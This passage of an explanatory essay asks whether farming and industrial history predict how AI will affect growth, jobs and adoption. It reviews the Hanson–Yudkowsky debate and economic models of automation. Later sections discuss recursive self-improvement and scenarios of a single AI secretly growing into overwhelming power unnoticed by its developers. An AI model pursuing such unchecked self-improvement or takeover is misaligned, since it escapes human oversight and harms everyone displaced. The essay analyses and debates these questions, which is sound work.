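Most handloom weavers stayed in the trade for years. The statistician George Henry Wood later estimated that the cotton industry had about 240,000 of them in both 1820 and 1830. The number fell to about 43,000 by 1850. Job counts alone would have shown no displacement in the 1820s, although weavers' pay had already collapsed. Weavers had few other jobs to go to, since a factory needed far fewer people to produce the same cloth. Friedrich Engels, who observed the weavers in Manchester in the 1840s, described them working 18 hours a day and barely surviving.

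The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machines. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book in which he accepted that machines could make some workers redundant and leave labourers worse off even as the country's income grew.

Most other workers also gained little at first. By Allen's figures, British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%, so someone who started work in 1780 could have spent a whole working life without seeing wages rise much. Over the next 60 years, wages grew faster than output per worker and caught up. Historians dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark has calculated a larger rise in the early period.

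### Why new work appeared

Wages recovered partly because people found new kinds of work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effects of a new technology on workers into several parts, including the loss of tasks to machines (the displacement effect) and the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Automating one job can also raise demand for workers in the next stage of production, as it did for the early weavers.

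In Kishtainy's summary of their work, displacement dominated in the early Industrial Revolution and reinstatement grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam engines needed mechanics, telephone exchanges needed operators, and larger companies needed clerks and managers. Most of these jobs did not exist in 1800. They appeared because each new machine could do only a few tasks, and people were still the cheapest way to do the surrounding work.

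Allen's explanation puts more weight on capital. New machines and growing cities required a great deal of investment, which came mostly from profits. While capital was scarce, its owners took most of the gains. Wages rose once there was enough capital for each worker.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, another economist, argue that policy also mattered. Workers had little political power in the early decades. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, and in 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for weavers. In 1819, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of about 60,000 people calling for political reform, killing up to 18. Later reforms gave Manchester its first members of Parliament (1832), sent inspectors into factories to enforce limits on child labour (1833), and repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive (1840s).

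The timing fits all three explanations, so one country's history can't show how much each contributed. American wages stayed high and productivity rose in the 1920s after Congress restricted immigration, which is some evidence that policy mattered. But none of the British reforms saved handweaving. A minimum wage might have kept the weavers' pay up for a while, but it would also have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Policy probably affected how the gains and losses were shared more than it affected whether the old trade survived.

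Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that governments should steer AI towards helping people do more skilled work. Nurse practitioners in the United States, for example, already do some work that once required a doctor, and better tools could let them do more. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, doubts that this would be enough if AI could do any mental task, because there might then be few jobs left that only people could do. The reinstatement effect depends on people being better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks, as they were throughout the nineteenth century.

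### The case for another slow transition

In 2024, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, used the record of steam and electricity to argue that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy. Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines from 1712. Steam engines took more than 50 years after that to become useful in factories, and about a century to become useful for ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses 200 years after Newcomen's engine. Crawford says the first version of a technology suits only a few uses, and people then have to make it more powerful and reliable and redesign whole systems around it.

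He thinks AI could eventually begin a new age with sustained growth of 10% a year or more, so he comes close to accepting the growth claim. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guesses that AI will take decades. Hanson measured the same two transitions in doubling times instead of calendar years, and used them to forecast a change within about five years.

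It is also unclear when Crawford's timeline should start for AI. One reader asked what AI's equivalent of the steam engine is. It could be ChatGPT, the neural networks of the 2010s or the digital computer. If it is the computer, most of the slow decades may already have passed.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a fuller version of the argument. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform society but reject the idea that it resembles a separate species beyond human control. They use the label as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it.

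In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. In Narayanan's World Bank slides, a large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Adoption begins when people use the editor to write simple programs, and continues as it changes what they do. A company can release a better model overnight, but people need time to change their habits and learn which mistakes to watch for, and organisations and laws change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption to take decades, as it did with earlier technologies of this kind. They note that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours.

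They have kept to this position. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought the essay new readers. They found the new interest odd, because a forecast about decades shouldn't depend on one product. The same caution applies to impressive releases, though a long enough series of them would be evidence against the forecast.

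### AI that helps with its own adoption

The main reply to both arguments is that people did all the reorganising in the past. Engineers had to discover that each machine should have its own motor, factory owners had to believe them, and workers had to learn the new layout. A sufficiently capable AI system could do part of this itself by studying how an office works, rewriting the software, moving the records and answering the staff's questions. One of Crawford's readers said that fitting a new technology into an existing business takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, and that AI could supply those hours.

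Suppose, for example, that a change takes 30 years, of which people spend 20 working out new methods and training each other and 10 putting up buildings. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole change takes 12 years. If AI makes that part a thousand times as fast, the whole change still takes just over 10 years, because the building work is no faster.

The reply is stronger where AI replaces a worker or supplier outright. An artist may need years to learn new software, but a customer who prefers a computer-generated picture can stop hiring the artist the same day. Another of Crawford's readers had planned to commission ornamental letters for his website, but dropped the plan the evening he found that an image generator was good enough. The power loom replaced workers more slowly because someone had to build a factory for it first.

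New companies can also adopt AI without waiting for old ones to change. If a firm designed around AI does the same work for half the price, it can take customers from firms that are still deciding how to respond. Farming spread through much of Europe in a similar way, because farmers multiplied rather than because foragers learned to farm.

However, the reply depends on AI being able to carry out long, poorly defined projects in organisations where much of the important knowledge is unwritten. If AI still needs close supervision, it adds to the managers' work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument largely holds.

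### Slow adoption of a different kind of thing

A second reply is that AI may have little in common with steam even if it spreads slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the pace, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. A gradual transformation can still differ in kind from every earlier one. Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, whereas AI could take over the thinking.

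The essay also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, if we allow for how little most people used AI and how expensive computers were. The critic thinks smartphones and social media are better comparisons, because they spread in years rather than decades. The critic also points out that a survey of adults misses the companies that build AI into their own systems.

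The logical point seems right, and it affects the claim about displacement more than the claim about speed. A slow transition would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't guarantee new work at the end. Handloom weavers had decades to leave their trade, and many still had nowhere better to go. But AI's differences from electricity don't by themselves mean that hospitals or courts will adopt it any faster.

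### Which delays would remain

Owners of steam-powered mills kept them because they had already paid for them. Employers have no such reason to delay replacing salaried workers with AI, because a salary is a running cost that ends with the job, apart from notice and redundancy pay. Past investment should therefore delay AI less than it delayed the electric motor. The need for computers, data centres and a power supply would still delay the use of AI on a large scale.

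Physical work would cause longer delays. Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested whether the economy was approaching unlimited growth driven by computing and found that most of the conditions for this were far from met. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and calm crying toddlers before it could take over completely. Advanced AI is defined by mental work, so it wouldn't need to do any of these things to qualify. But even with a perfect design for a railway, someone still has to lay the track, and the long lags for solar cells and electric cars show that modern technologies can still spread slowly when people have to build and install them.

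Laws can delay a technology that already works. A state that requires a doctor's signature on a prescription will go on requiring it until legislators change the rule, however good the software is. People who stand to lose their jobs will also have a reason to oppose adoption, and many of them, such as doctors and lawyers, are much better organised than the handloom weavers were. But governments that fear falling behind can speed adoption up, as Japan's did.

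Lack of trust may be the hardest cause of delay to remove, because customers and regulators will want evidence that doesn't come from the AI itself. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that does a task correctly nine times out of ten may still be useless to a hospital if nobody can tell which attempt will fail. Tests can provide some of this evidence, but rare failures only show up after long use. An advertising company can accept that risk today and correct mistakes as it finds them, but a nuclear power company will want years of records first.

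## The objection that AI changes who does the inventing

The people who invented farming and industrial machinery had much the same brains, and others learned to use their inventions at roughly the speed people have always learned. An AI that did the inventing itself would change that. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that farming and industry are therefore the wrong cases to compare with AI. Bloggers were still debating his argument and Hanson's replies in 2023.

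### A fixed searcher

Yudkowsky treats invention as a search, and his argument depends on what does the searching. Car parts put together at random almost never make something that drives, so finding a working arrangement means picking it out from a vast number of useless ones.

For most of the history of life, new designs came from natural selection. Organisms varied, the more successful ones left more offspring, and those offspring varied in turn. Over billions of years this produced eyes, wings and cats. But a cat, however well adapted, did not improve natural selection itself, which kept working by the same simple process. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as sex, which let selection combine genes from two parents.

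Human brains then took over much of the search. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interacting parts in an afternoon. People could also build on each other's discoveries, so knowledge grew faster and faster. But the human brain stayed nearly the same. We have the same brain regions as the first farmers, and nobody has redesigned them yet.

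On this view, human brains did the inventing behind both farming and industry. These revolutions changed what people knew and how many people there were, but not how a brain gets from a problem to an idea. An AI that redesigned itself would be better at inventing afterwards, and might then find further improvements that its earlier version would have missed. This is called recursive improvement. All past growth figures come from a world in which the main inventors, humans, couldn't do this.

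Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The engineers who produced that trend all thought at human speed. If engineers could think a million times as fast, the next doubling would surely take less time, even if nobody could calculate how much less. He had no objection to extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would still be human. He also accepts the outside view for projects like the couple's kitchen, where the past cases have similar causes, but he distrusts it when the cause of a trend is about to change.

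### The replicator and the brain

Yudkowsky thinks the best comparison for self-improving AI is the first replicator, the molecule or set of molecules that began to copy itself and so started natural selection. He supposes that it had one chance in 10^30 of forming by accident. Making ten billion copies would then have made it ten billion times as common. But the copying errors mattered more than this increase, because some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and some of their faulty copies were better still.

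He also imagines someone replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would shrink to almost nothing, but evolution would have advanced by billions of years, and the lost mass would return after a few easy doublings. Someone who measured life by its quantity, as an economist measures output, would record the change as a setback.

His other precedent is the human brain. He imagines two observers who have watched evolution from the start and now see the first talking hominids. One expects these creatures to design complex machines within centuries. The other replies that good designs have always taken millions of years, and that chimpanzees will surely keep up because they share 95% of their DNA with hominids. The second observer reasons carefully from the evolutionary record but is completely wrong.

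The story is persuasive partly because we know the outcome. An observer who expected a break with the past at every novelty would have been wrong far more often than a sceptic. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also questions what the human case shows. Evolution selected hominids for surviving and getting on well in groups, never for skill at physics. Our ancestors may have improved steadily in those traits, with skill at physics as a late by-product. Engineers aiming directly at such skills might pass through many intermediate stages. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which let them share discoveries, than to cleverer individuals. In that case, the arrival of humans was partly an improvement in copying, much as Hanson describes farming and industry.

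Hanson doesn't dispute the history, and his own list of transitions includes the first humans alongside farming and industry. The two men disagree about whether these three transitions belong in the same category.

### Choosing what counts as similar

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had almost finished his argument once he used the word "singularity" for both AI and the earlier transitions. Those transitions each multiplied the growth rate by 60 or more, so grouping AI with them leads almost automatically to a forecast of a similar jump. But growth figures from before AI can't settle whether AI belongs in the group.

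Yudkowsky compares two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. You could note that other people who drank it died. Or you could know that hemlock contains coniine, which stops nerves from controlling muscles, and predict his death even if nobody had ever drunk it before. Yudkowsky thinks predicting something new requires the second kind of reasoning, in which we start from parts we understand and work out what they will do in a new arrangement.

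Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that all reasoning about new things ignores most details and keeps a few. You need little more than a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but you need its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask may resemble a hammer as a wall decoration and be nothing like it as a tool, so which features matter depends on the purpose. Yudkowsky's idea of a searcher is also an abstraction, since it groups natural selection, brains and software, which have almost nothing in common physically.

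Hanson sees a choice between sets of abstractions, and he prefers those that have already worked. He says thousands of researchers have spent decades testing the ideas of growth economics against one another and against data. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his ideas himself, and few other researchers had tried to use or refute them. In the terms of growth economics, Yudkowsky's AI is fairly familiar. It is a system that depends mainly on what it knows and suddenly grows faster because of a new kind of feedback. Farming and industry also brought sudden increases in growth, probably because of new feedback, so Hanson considers them relevantly similar.

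Hanson is right that Yudkowsky can't forecast without abstractions. But people did the research in every economy that economists have studied, so even growth economics' long record of successful tests can't show how an economy would behave without human researchers. Yudkowsky made this point by asking Hanson what would have happened to Moore's law if, from 1970, computers had been able to run researchers as capable as people. Hanson referred him to his 1998 model of machine workers. Yudkowsky replied that the model included cheaper workers but not faster-thinking ones, so it had not been tested on the point in dispute either.

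*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a 2023 post in which Hanson restated his position, asks how forecasters should decide when to extend a trend. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York, which would change the economy within minutes, far faster than any past transition. But nobody would use the history of economic transitions to predict whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth. We know this history is irrelevant because we can work out what a bomb does. So we have to reason about causes before we can tell which trends apply.

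That seems correct, but it doesn't give a better estimate than the trend does. One commenter who defended the historical estimates objected that the critic had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating rates. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that his method could support only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here". Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, so someone could accept his trend with those odds and still take seriously the possibility of a complete break from it.

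### A test against the past

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He reasoned that if changes to the searcher matter most, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture. Improvements to an existing searcher, such as sex, writing and science, should have produced smaller increases, and ordinary inventions the smallest.

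The record doesn't fit this ranking well. Hanson lists five dramatic events in the fossil record between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, from the first cells to the first animals, and perhaps two of them changed how evolution works. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although only the first involved a new kind of brain. Writing can't have caused farming, because the earliest known writing is thousands of years younger, few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking appeared in many places before the Industrial Revolution without starting one. Hanson asks why anyone should expect the next change to the searcher to increase growth if earlier changes didn't cause the past increases.

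Yudkowsky replied that growth is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food. It may replace the old kind, but if the number of rabbits is fixed, there will then be fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better design. Farming hadn't occurred to Yudkowsky as a major innovation. He thought it had improved the search for better designs indirectly, since it led to more people and surplus food, which supported cities, full-time specialists and eventually writing. He also said that ordinary inventions would dominate any historical record because changes to whatever does the searching are so rare.

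Hanson's claim that humans brought an increase similar in size to the later ones depends on comparing the growth of animal brains before humans with the growth of the human population afterwards. These are different quantities, so it is hard to know what their ratio means. Yudkowsky avoids this test by separating better search from faster growth, but he then needs a further argument that a better searcher would make the economy grow faster. The two ended up closer than they began, with Hanson proposing they agree that an innovation's importance depends on much more than whether it changes the searcher, though such changes may be larger on average.

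### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky also makes an argument about feedback. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, the process dies out. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on itself makes it faster, and if its search for optimisations is limited by time, the faster version can find further speedups. But if the first round makes it 20% faster and k is 0.2, the second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. When k is below 1, an initial gain of G grows to G/(1 − k), so with a k of 0.9 the final gain is ten times the initial one. When k is 1 or above, the total gain has no limit.

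Small differences near 1 can therefore be decisive. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each uranium atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 further splits, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the radiation would have faded away.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, attempted recursive improvement. It used rules of thumb to design fleets for a war game and circuits for computer chips, and it could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It beat human players to become champion of the war game. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules.

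Yudkowsky concludes from cases like these that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively. He thinks it would improve at a pace people could follow only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he considers very unlikely.

Hanson compares this to a start-up's business plan. The founders try many models of future demand and find that nearly all predict either failure or billions in profit. They conclude that even a 0.1% chance of billions makes the company a good investment. But very few million-dollar investments ever make billions, however many models predict success. He adds that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. AI Impacts likewise points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate anything.

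Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the evolution from *Homo erectus* to us didn't take ten times as long as the evolution that produced *Homo erectus*. Hanson thought this evidence was far from sufficient, and it seems a weak basis for predicting how hard it will be for engineers to improve software.

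There are also more possibilities between stalling and exploding than Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose an AI's ability, y, grows at a rate proportional to y^p. If p is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, and if p is 1, it grows by a steady percentage. If p is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing forever, but by a falling percentage. With a p of 0.5, for example, the AI is eventually about four times as capable after twice as long. Yudkowsky could reply that even this growth might take an hour or a million years, since it need not follow human timescales. But when an AI helps human researchers, progress initially depends on how fast they work. The AI speeds them up a little at first and then more, so it seems likely that people could keep up with the progress for a period, though that period could be short.

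### Could one team pull ahead?

Hanson mainly doubted that a single AI would overtake everyone else. In the debate's opening posts, he described UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest real case was that of Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, whose team never came close to displacing anyone.

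Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The true gain would be 2%, because the software couldn't help writers think of good sentences. Most of the work of improving computers was also human thinking, and far more people were doing it outside Engelbart's team than in it. Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky replied that the only gains that counted were those that helped people make even better tools.

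If Yudkowsky is right, Engelbart's failure is evidence about tools that people use, but not about a tool that thinks. It still counts against the belief that a good idea and a head start are enough. Hanson made a related point about cities in 2010. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a perfect one and take over the world. A city works well because people have got thousands of details right, and he thinks minds are similar.

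In November 2008 Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He judged that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. "Hand-coded" distinguished such an AI from a computer copy of a human brain. The odds don't apply directly to today's leading systems, because developers train neural networks on data instead of writing their rules by hand. Despite their disagreement, both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented.

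In his 2023 post, Hanson predicted a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He argued that one AI could take over sooner only if its owners kept the key innovation from competitors while the AI grew, and the AI solved enormous problems of internal coordination. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent AI could build an economy of its own and would find coordination easy. A commenter pointed out that the AI would become superintelligent only after its rapid growth, so its superintelligence can't explain why nobody noticed or stopped that growth.

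Another commenter gave a better answer, which doesn't assume superintelligence. In 2023, developers had no good way to measure a system's dangerous abilities during training and no automatic way to stop training when one appeared, so they might miss the early growth through ordinary carelessness. That makes a surprise more plausible, but it doesn't show that competitors would be far behind, especially if employees could leave and take their knowledge with them.

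### Kind or degree

People have been getting better at inventing for a long time. Writing let them build on the work of strangers who had died centuries earlier. Science gave them better ways to check ideas, and machine tools let engineers make more accurate machine tools. Hanson saw each of these as adding to what people can deliberately improve, and asked Yudkowsky why only changes to the mind should count as recursive.

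Yudkowsky answered that the earlier improvements left the most powerful part, the human brain, unchanged. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for adjusting beliefs to new evidence, did not automatically start to think by it. Teaching people to test ideas by experiment works only because they have human brains, and it would not work with chimpanzees. He defined a recursive process as one whose final product feeds back into the design of the thing that started it. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", he wrote that people must accept that inventing farming differs from rewriting one's own code before they can argue about whether the results would be similar.

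The difference looks like one of degree while people still do part of the work, but it becomes one of kind when they do none. Suppose that AI does half of all research instantly and people do the other half at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and if AI does 99%, a hundred times. These effects are large, but they follow the same pattern as the gains from better machine tools in a factory. Once AI does all the work, human speed no longer limits research, and the only limits left are other things, such as the time that experiments take.

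AI could change who does the inventing without rewriting its own code. If developers ran a million copies of a good AI researcher that never changed, most inventors would no longer be human. A more likely route today is for AI systems to help design and train their successors, so that the inventor changes with each generation. Some companies now try to measure how much AI systems help.

Arguments from 2025 also differ mainly on whether AI will do research without people. If large models are a cultural technology like writing, as Farrell and colleagues argue, or a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people will still do the inventing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a milder version of Yudkowsky's objection that leaves out recursive improvement. If AI does research without people, as advanced AI would by definition, the comparison with writing no longer holds.

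### What the objection would change

If the objection is right, the speed claim fails. The transitions to farming and industry took as long as they did partly because people had to think of each improvement and teach it to others. Measuring the transitions in doubling times instead of years doesn't help, because the doubling times also depended on how fast people invented and learned. In that case, we can't infer from the past whether a transition in which AI does the inventing would take five months, five years or fifty years.

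The growth claim is still plausible, but this objection removes the support for its specific numbers. Yudkowsky compared two possible next steps: a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, and a self-improving AI. The drugs might bring the economy's doubling time down to something like seven years, while the AI might change it radically. He thought it absurd to predict a doubling time of one month for both. Hanson replied that his figure was an overall estimate that didn't depend on knowing the cause. That answer is reasonable if we have no idea what is coming, but much less useful when we ask about AI in particular. The separate argument that AI could replace labour throughout the economy still stands, because it doesn't rely on farming or industry as a precedent.

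The spread claim depends largely on who receives the gains. Hanson asked why other AIs wouldn't soon acquire whatever one AI discovered, as farmers and manufacturers learned from their neighbours. Yudkowsky thought AIs were unlikely to trade improvements this way, but said that even if they did, people couldn't join in, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson himself attributed humanity's huge lead over chimpanzees to the difficulty of passing innovations between species. So the gains might spread among the owners of AI systems without reaching anyone else through imitation.

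The displacement claim changes similarly. The Tunisian foragers who acquired herds could do everything a herder did, but a person can't take up the abilities of a redesigned mind. The fate of chimpanzees would then be a closer comparison than the fate of foragers, which would be too optimistic.

Even if AI does the inventing, the transition might not be sudden, because construction, law and mistrust would still slow adoption. A new system also usually has predecessors. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can be copied onto millions of computers at once but changes very little, because those computers already have a slightly worse player. Similarly, how abruptly human-level AI changed things would depend on how far below human level the best earlier system was. If that system could already do nearly as much, most of the change would have happened before human-level AI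 arrived.

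## Economic models of machines that replace human thinking

A steam shovel can dig as much as dozens of men, but somebody still has to drive it, decide where to dig and order the concrete. Cheaper digging leads to more building, which makes the work of the driver, the engineer and the bricklayer more valuable. The shovel is a substitute for the men with spades and a complement to everyone else on the site. Industrial machines took over some human tasks, mostly ones that needed strength or repetition, and raised the value of the rest, many of which involved thinking.

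A machine that replaces thinking could also do the jobs that displaced workers used to move into. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models this in an economy with many kinds of jobs, each of which complements all the others. For example, a computer that takes over the bookkeeping makes managers and salespeople more productive. While computers do only a few jobs, this effect dominates and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, few workers are left to benefit, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

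### Why the horse lost its work

In the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses. Trains carried goods between cities, but horses hauled them to and from the stations, and more trade meant more hauling. Horses kept this work, and ploughing, while engines were too heavy or expensive to do it. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over those tasks. American farmers had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

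Working horses had little to offer except muscle. A farmer keeps one only if its work is worth more than its feed and stabling, so once tractors could plough for less, farmers had no reason to breed more. Human wages could fall for the same reason. In Hanson's model, they can fall below what a person needs to live on if machines cost less than that to run.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them. In the model, average income per person can rise quickly while wages collapse, provided that people keep a constant share of all capital. *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Bet On It of a conversation with Hanson, describes the result as a world where machines vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people consume well above theirs. That level of consumption is an average, though, and most people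 today live on wages and own little that would replace that income.

People can also vote to tax the owners of the machines. Nineteenth-century British workers won reforms partly because employers needed them and they could strike. Workers whom nobody needs could still vote, but striking would give them no leverage, so this protection depends on governments continuing to respect their votes.

Finally, some customers prefer to have a person do the work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) mentions childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI itself. An essay from the Niskanen Center points out that yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. Even for horses, according to Trammell and Korinek, total spending has never come close to zero. This is less reassuring for individual workers, because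 a few racehorses can account for a lot of spending after most of the cart horses have gone.

### If one task in ten still needs a person

Suppose an economy needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and 100 equally able workers do one task each. Machines then learn to do 90 of the tasks for free. The 90 displaced workers move to the other ten tasks, which now have ten workers each instead of one. Output rises tenfold but then stops growing, however good the machines become at their 90 tasks, because doing more of those tasks is useless without more of the other ten.

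Wages rise tenfold too, since the machines are free and all the income goes to workers. But if machines then learn the last ten tasks, the same workers have nothing left to sell. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people will always have work.

The tenfold limit applies to the level of output, not to its growth rate. If machines take over the 90 tasks in ten years, output grows by about 26% a year, but if they take 50 years, it grows by less than 5% a year.

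Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can usually use a little more of what is cheap and a little less of what is expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another and people respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. With fixed proportions, σ is 0. If machines do a share β of all tasks for free, and workers spread evenly over the rest, output rises by a factor of

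(1 / (1 − β))^(1 / (1 − σ))

for any σ below 1.

| Share of tasks that machines do for free | Rise in output if σ is 0 | Rise in output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears. The bottleneck argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI. The table also assumes that displaced workers can do any of the remaining jobs, and that machines are free and unlimited. Advanced AI would do most mental work but might do no physical work. If mental tasks were half of the total and machines did all of them for free, output would, on these assumptions, rise to between two and four times its original level, which is a very large increase, and then stop rising.

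In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the tasks that people still do as "weak links", with σ below 1. They point out that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Part of their explanation is Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes much more productive, with farming as the standard example, its products get so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The slow-improving industries then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth.

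In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks every year. The tasks left to people shrink towards nothing, yet growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few things they do have become very expensive compared with everything else. A footnote adds that even with weak links, if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share of income can rise to 100%, and the economy ends up much as it would with no human tasks at all.

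Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a model of this type to American data. They find that machines' productivity at any given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because productivity at that task grows faster from then on. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of past growth to automation, although they warn in their draft that the numbers may change.

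Their forecasts vary widely with the scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's figure of 4% more output by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps visible only after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He himself expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

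In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects a delay before AI speeds up economic growth. A computer can do an enormous calculation in an instant, but people still decide which calculation is worth doing, so growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. He adds that AI could become dangerous well before it makes anyone much richer, because somebody who breaks a single link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage.

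### If machines do everything

Now suppose that machines do every task, including building more machines. The Niskanen Center essay describes this as closing the loop. Today, each extra machine adds a little less than the last one because there are only so many people to work with it, but a machine that needs no people avoids that problem. Output is then proportional to capital, meaning all the machines, buildings and equipment in use. If A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of

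g = sA − δ

Rich countries have capital worth roughly three years of output, so A, the annual output per unit of capital, is about one third. With a savings rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. This is close to the world economy's current growth rate, when people still do much of the work. Replacing everyone with machines is therefore not enough to cause explosive growth.

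For growth of 30% a year, sA has to be 35%. Even if people invested everything they produced and consumed nothing, growth would be only about 28% at capital's current productivity. With savings at 25%, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.4 units of output a year, more than four times as much as now. A new machine would then have to produce output worth its own cost in about nine months.

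Improvements in machines might raise growth to 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and argue that companies would have strong reasons to raise it once labour no longer limited what machines could produce. Improvement also adds directly to growth. The economy would need about 70 years to reach 30% growth if A rises by 2% a year, but only about 11 if A rises by 10%. Forecasts of explosive growth from automated production therefore depend mostly on how fast machines are expected to improve.

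People might also invest more. In his June 1998 article on the singularity, Hanson distinguished a slow growth mode from a fast one. In the slow mode, people stop investing when the return no longer makes up for the wait. In the fast mode, good investments never run short, so only the world's wealth limits investment. An economy of machines that build machines could be in the fast mode, because extra machines would not drive down the return.

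Land and raw materials could still hold growth back, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the ground in sunlight. If the supply of land is fixed and landowners keep receiving a constant share of income, long-run growth per person is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. With technology improving by 1% a year and a third of income going to capital, growth is 1% / 0.67, or 1.5% a year. If machines replace labour and 95% of income goes to capital, growth is 1% / 0.05, or 20% a year.

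Hanson's model reaches a high growth rate in a similar way. He gives labour a weight of 25% in production, ordinary computers 2% and other capital 50%, and he assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. Before machines can replace workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they can, the price of labour also halves every two years, so growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months.

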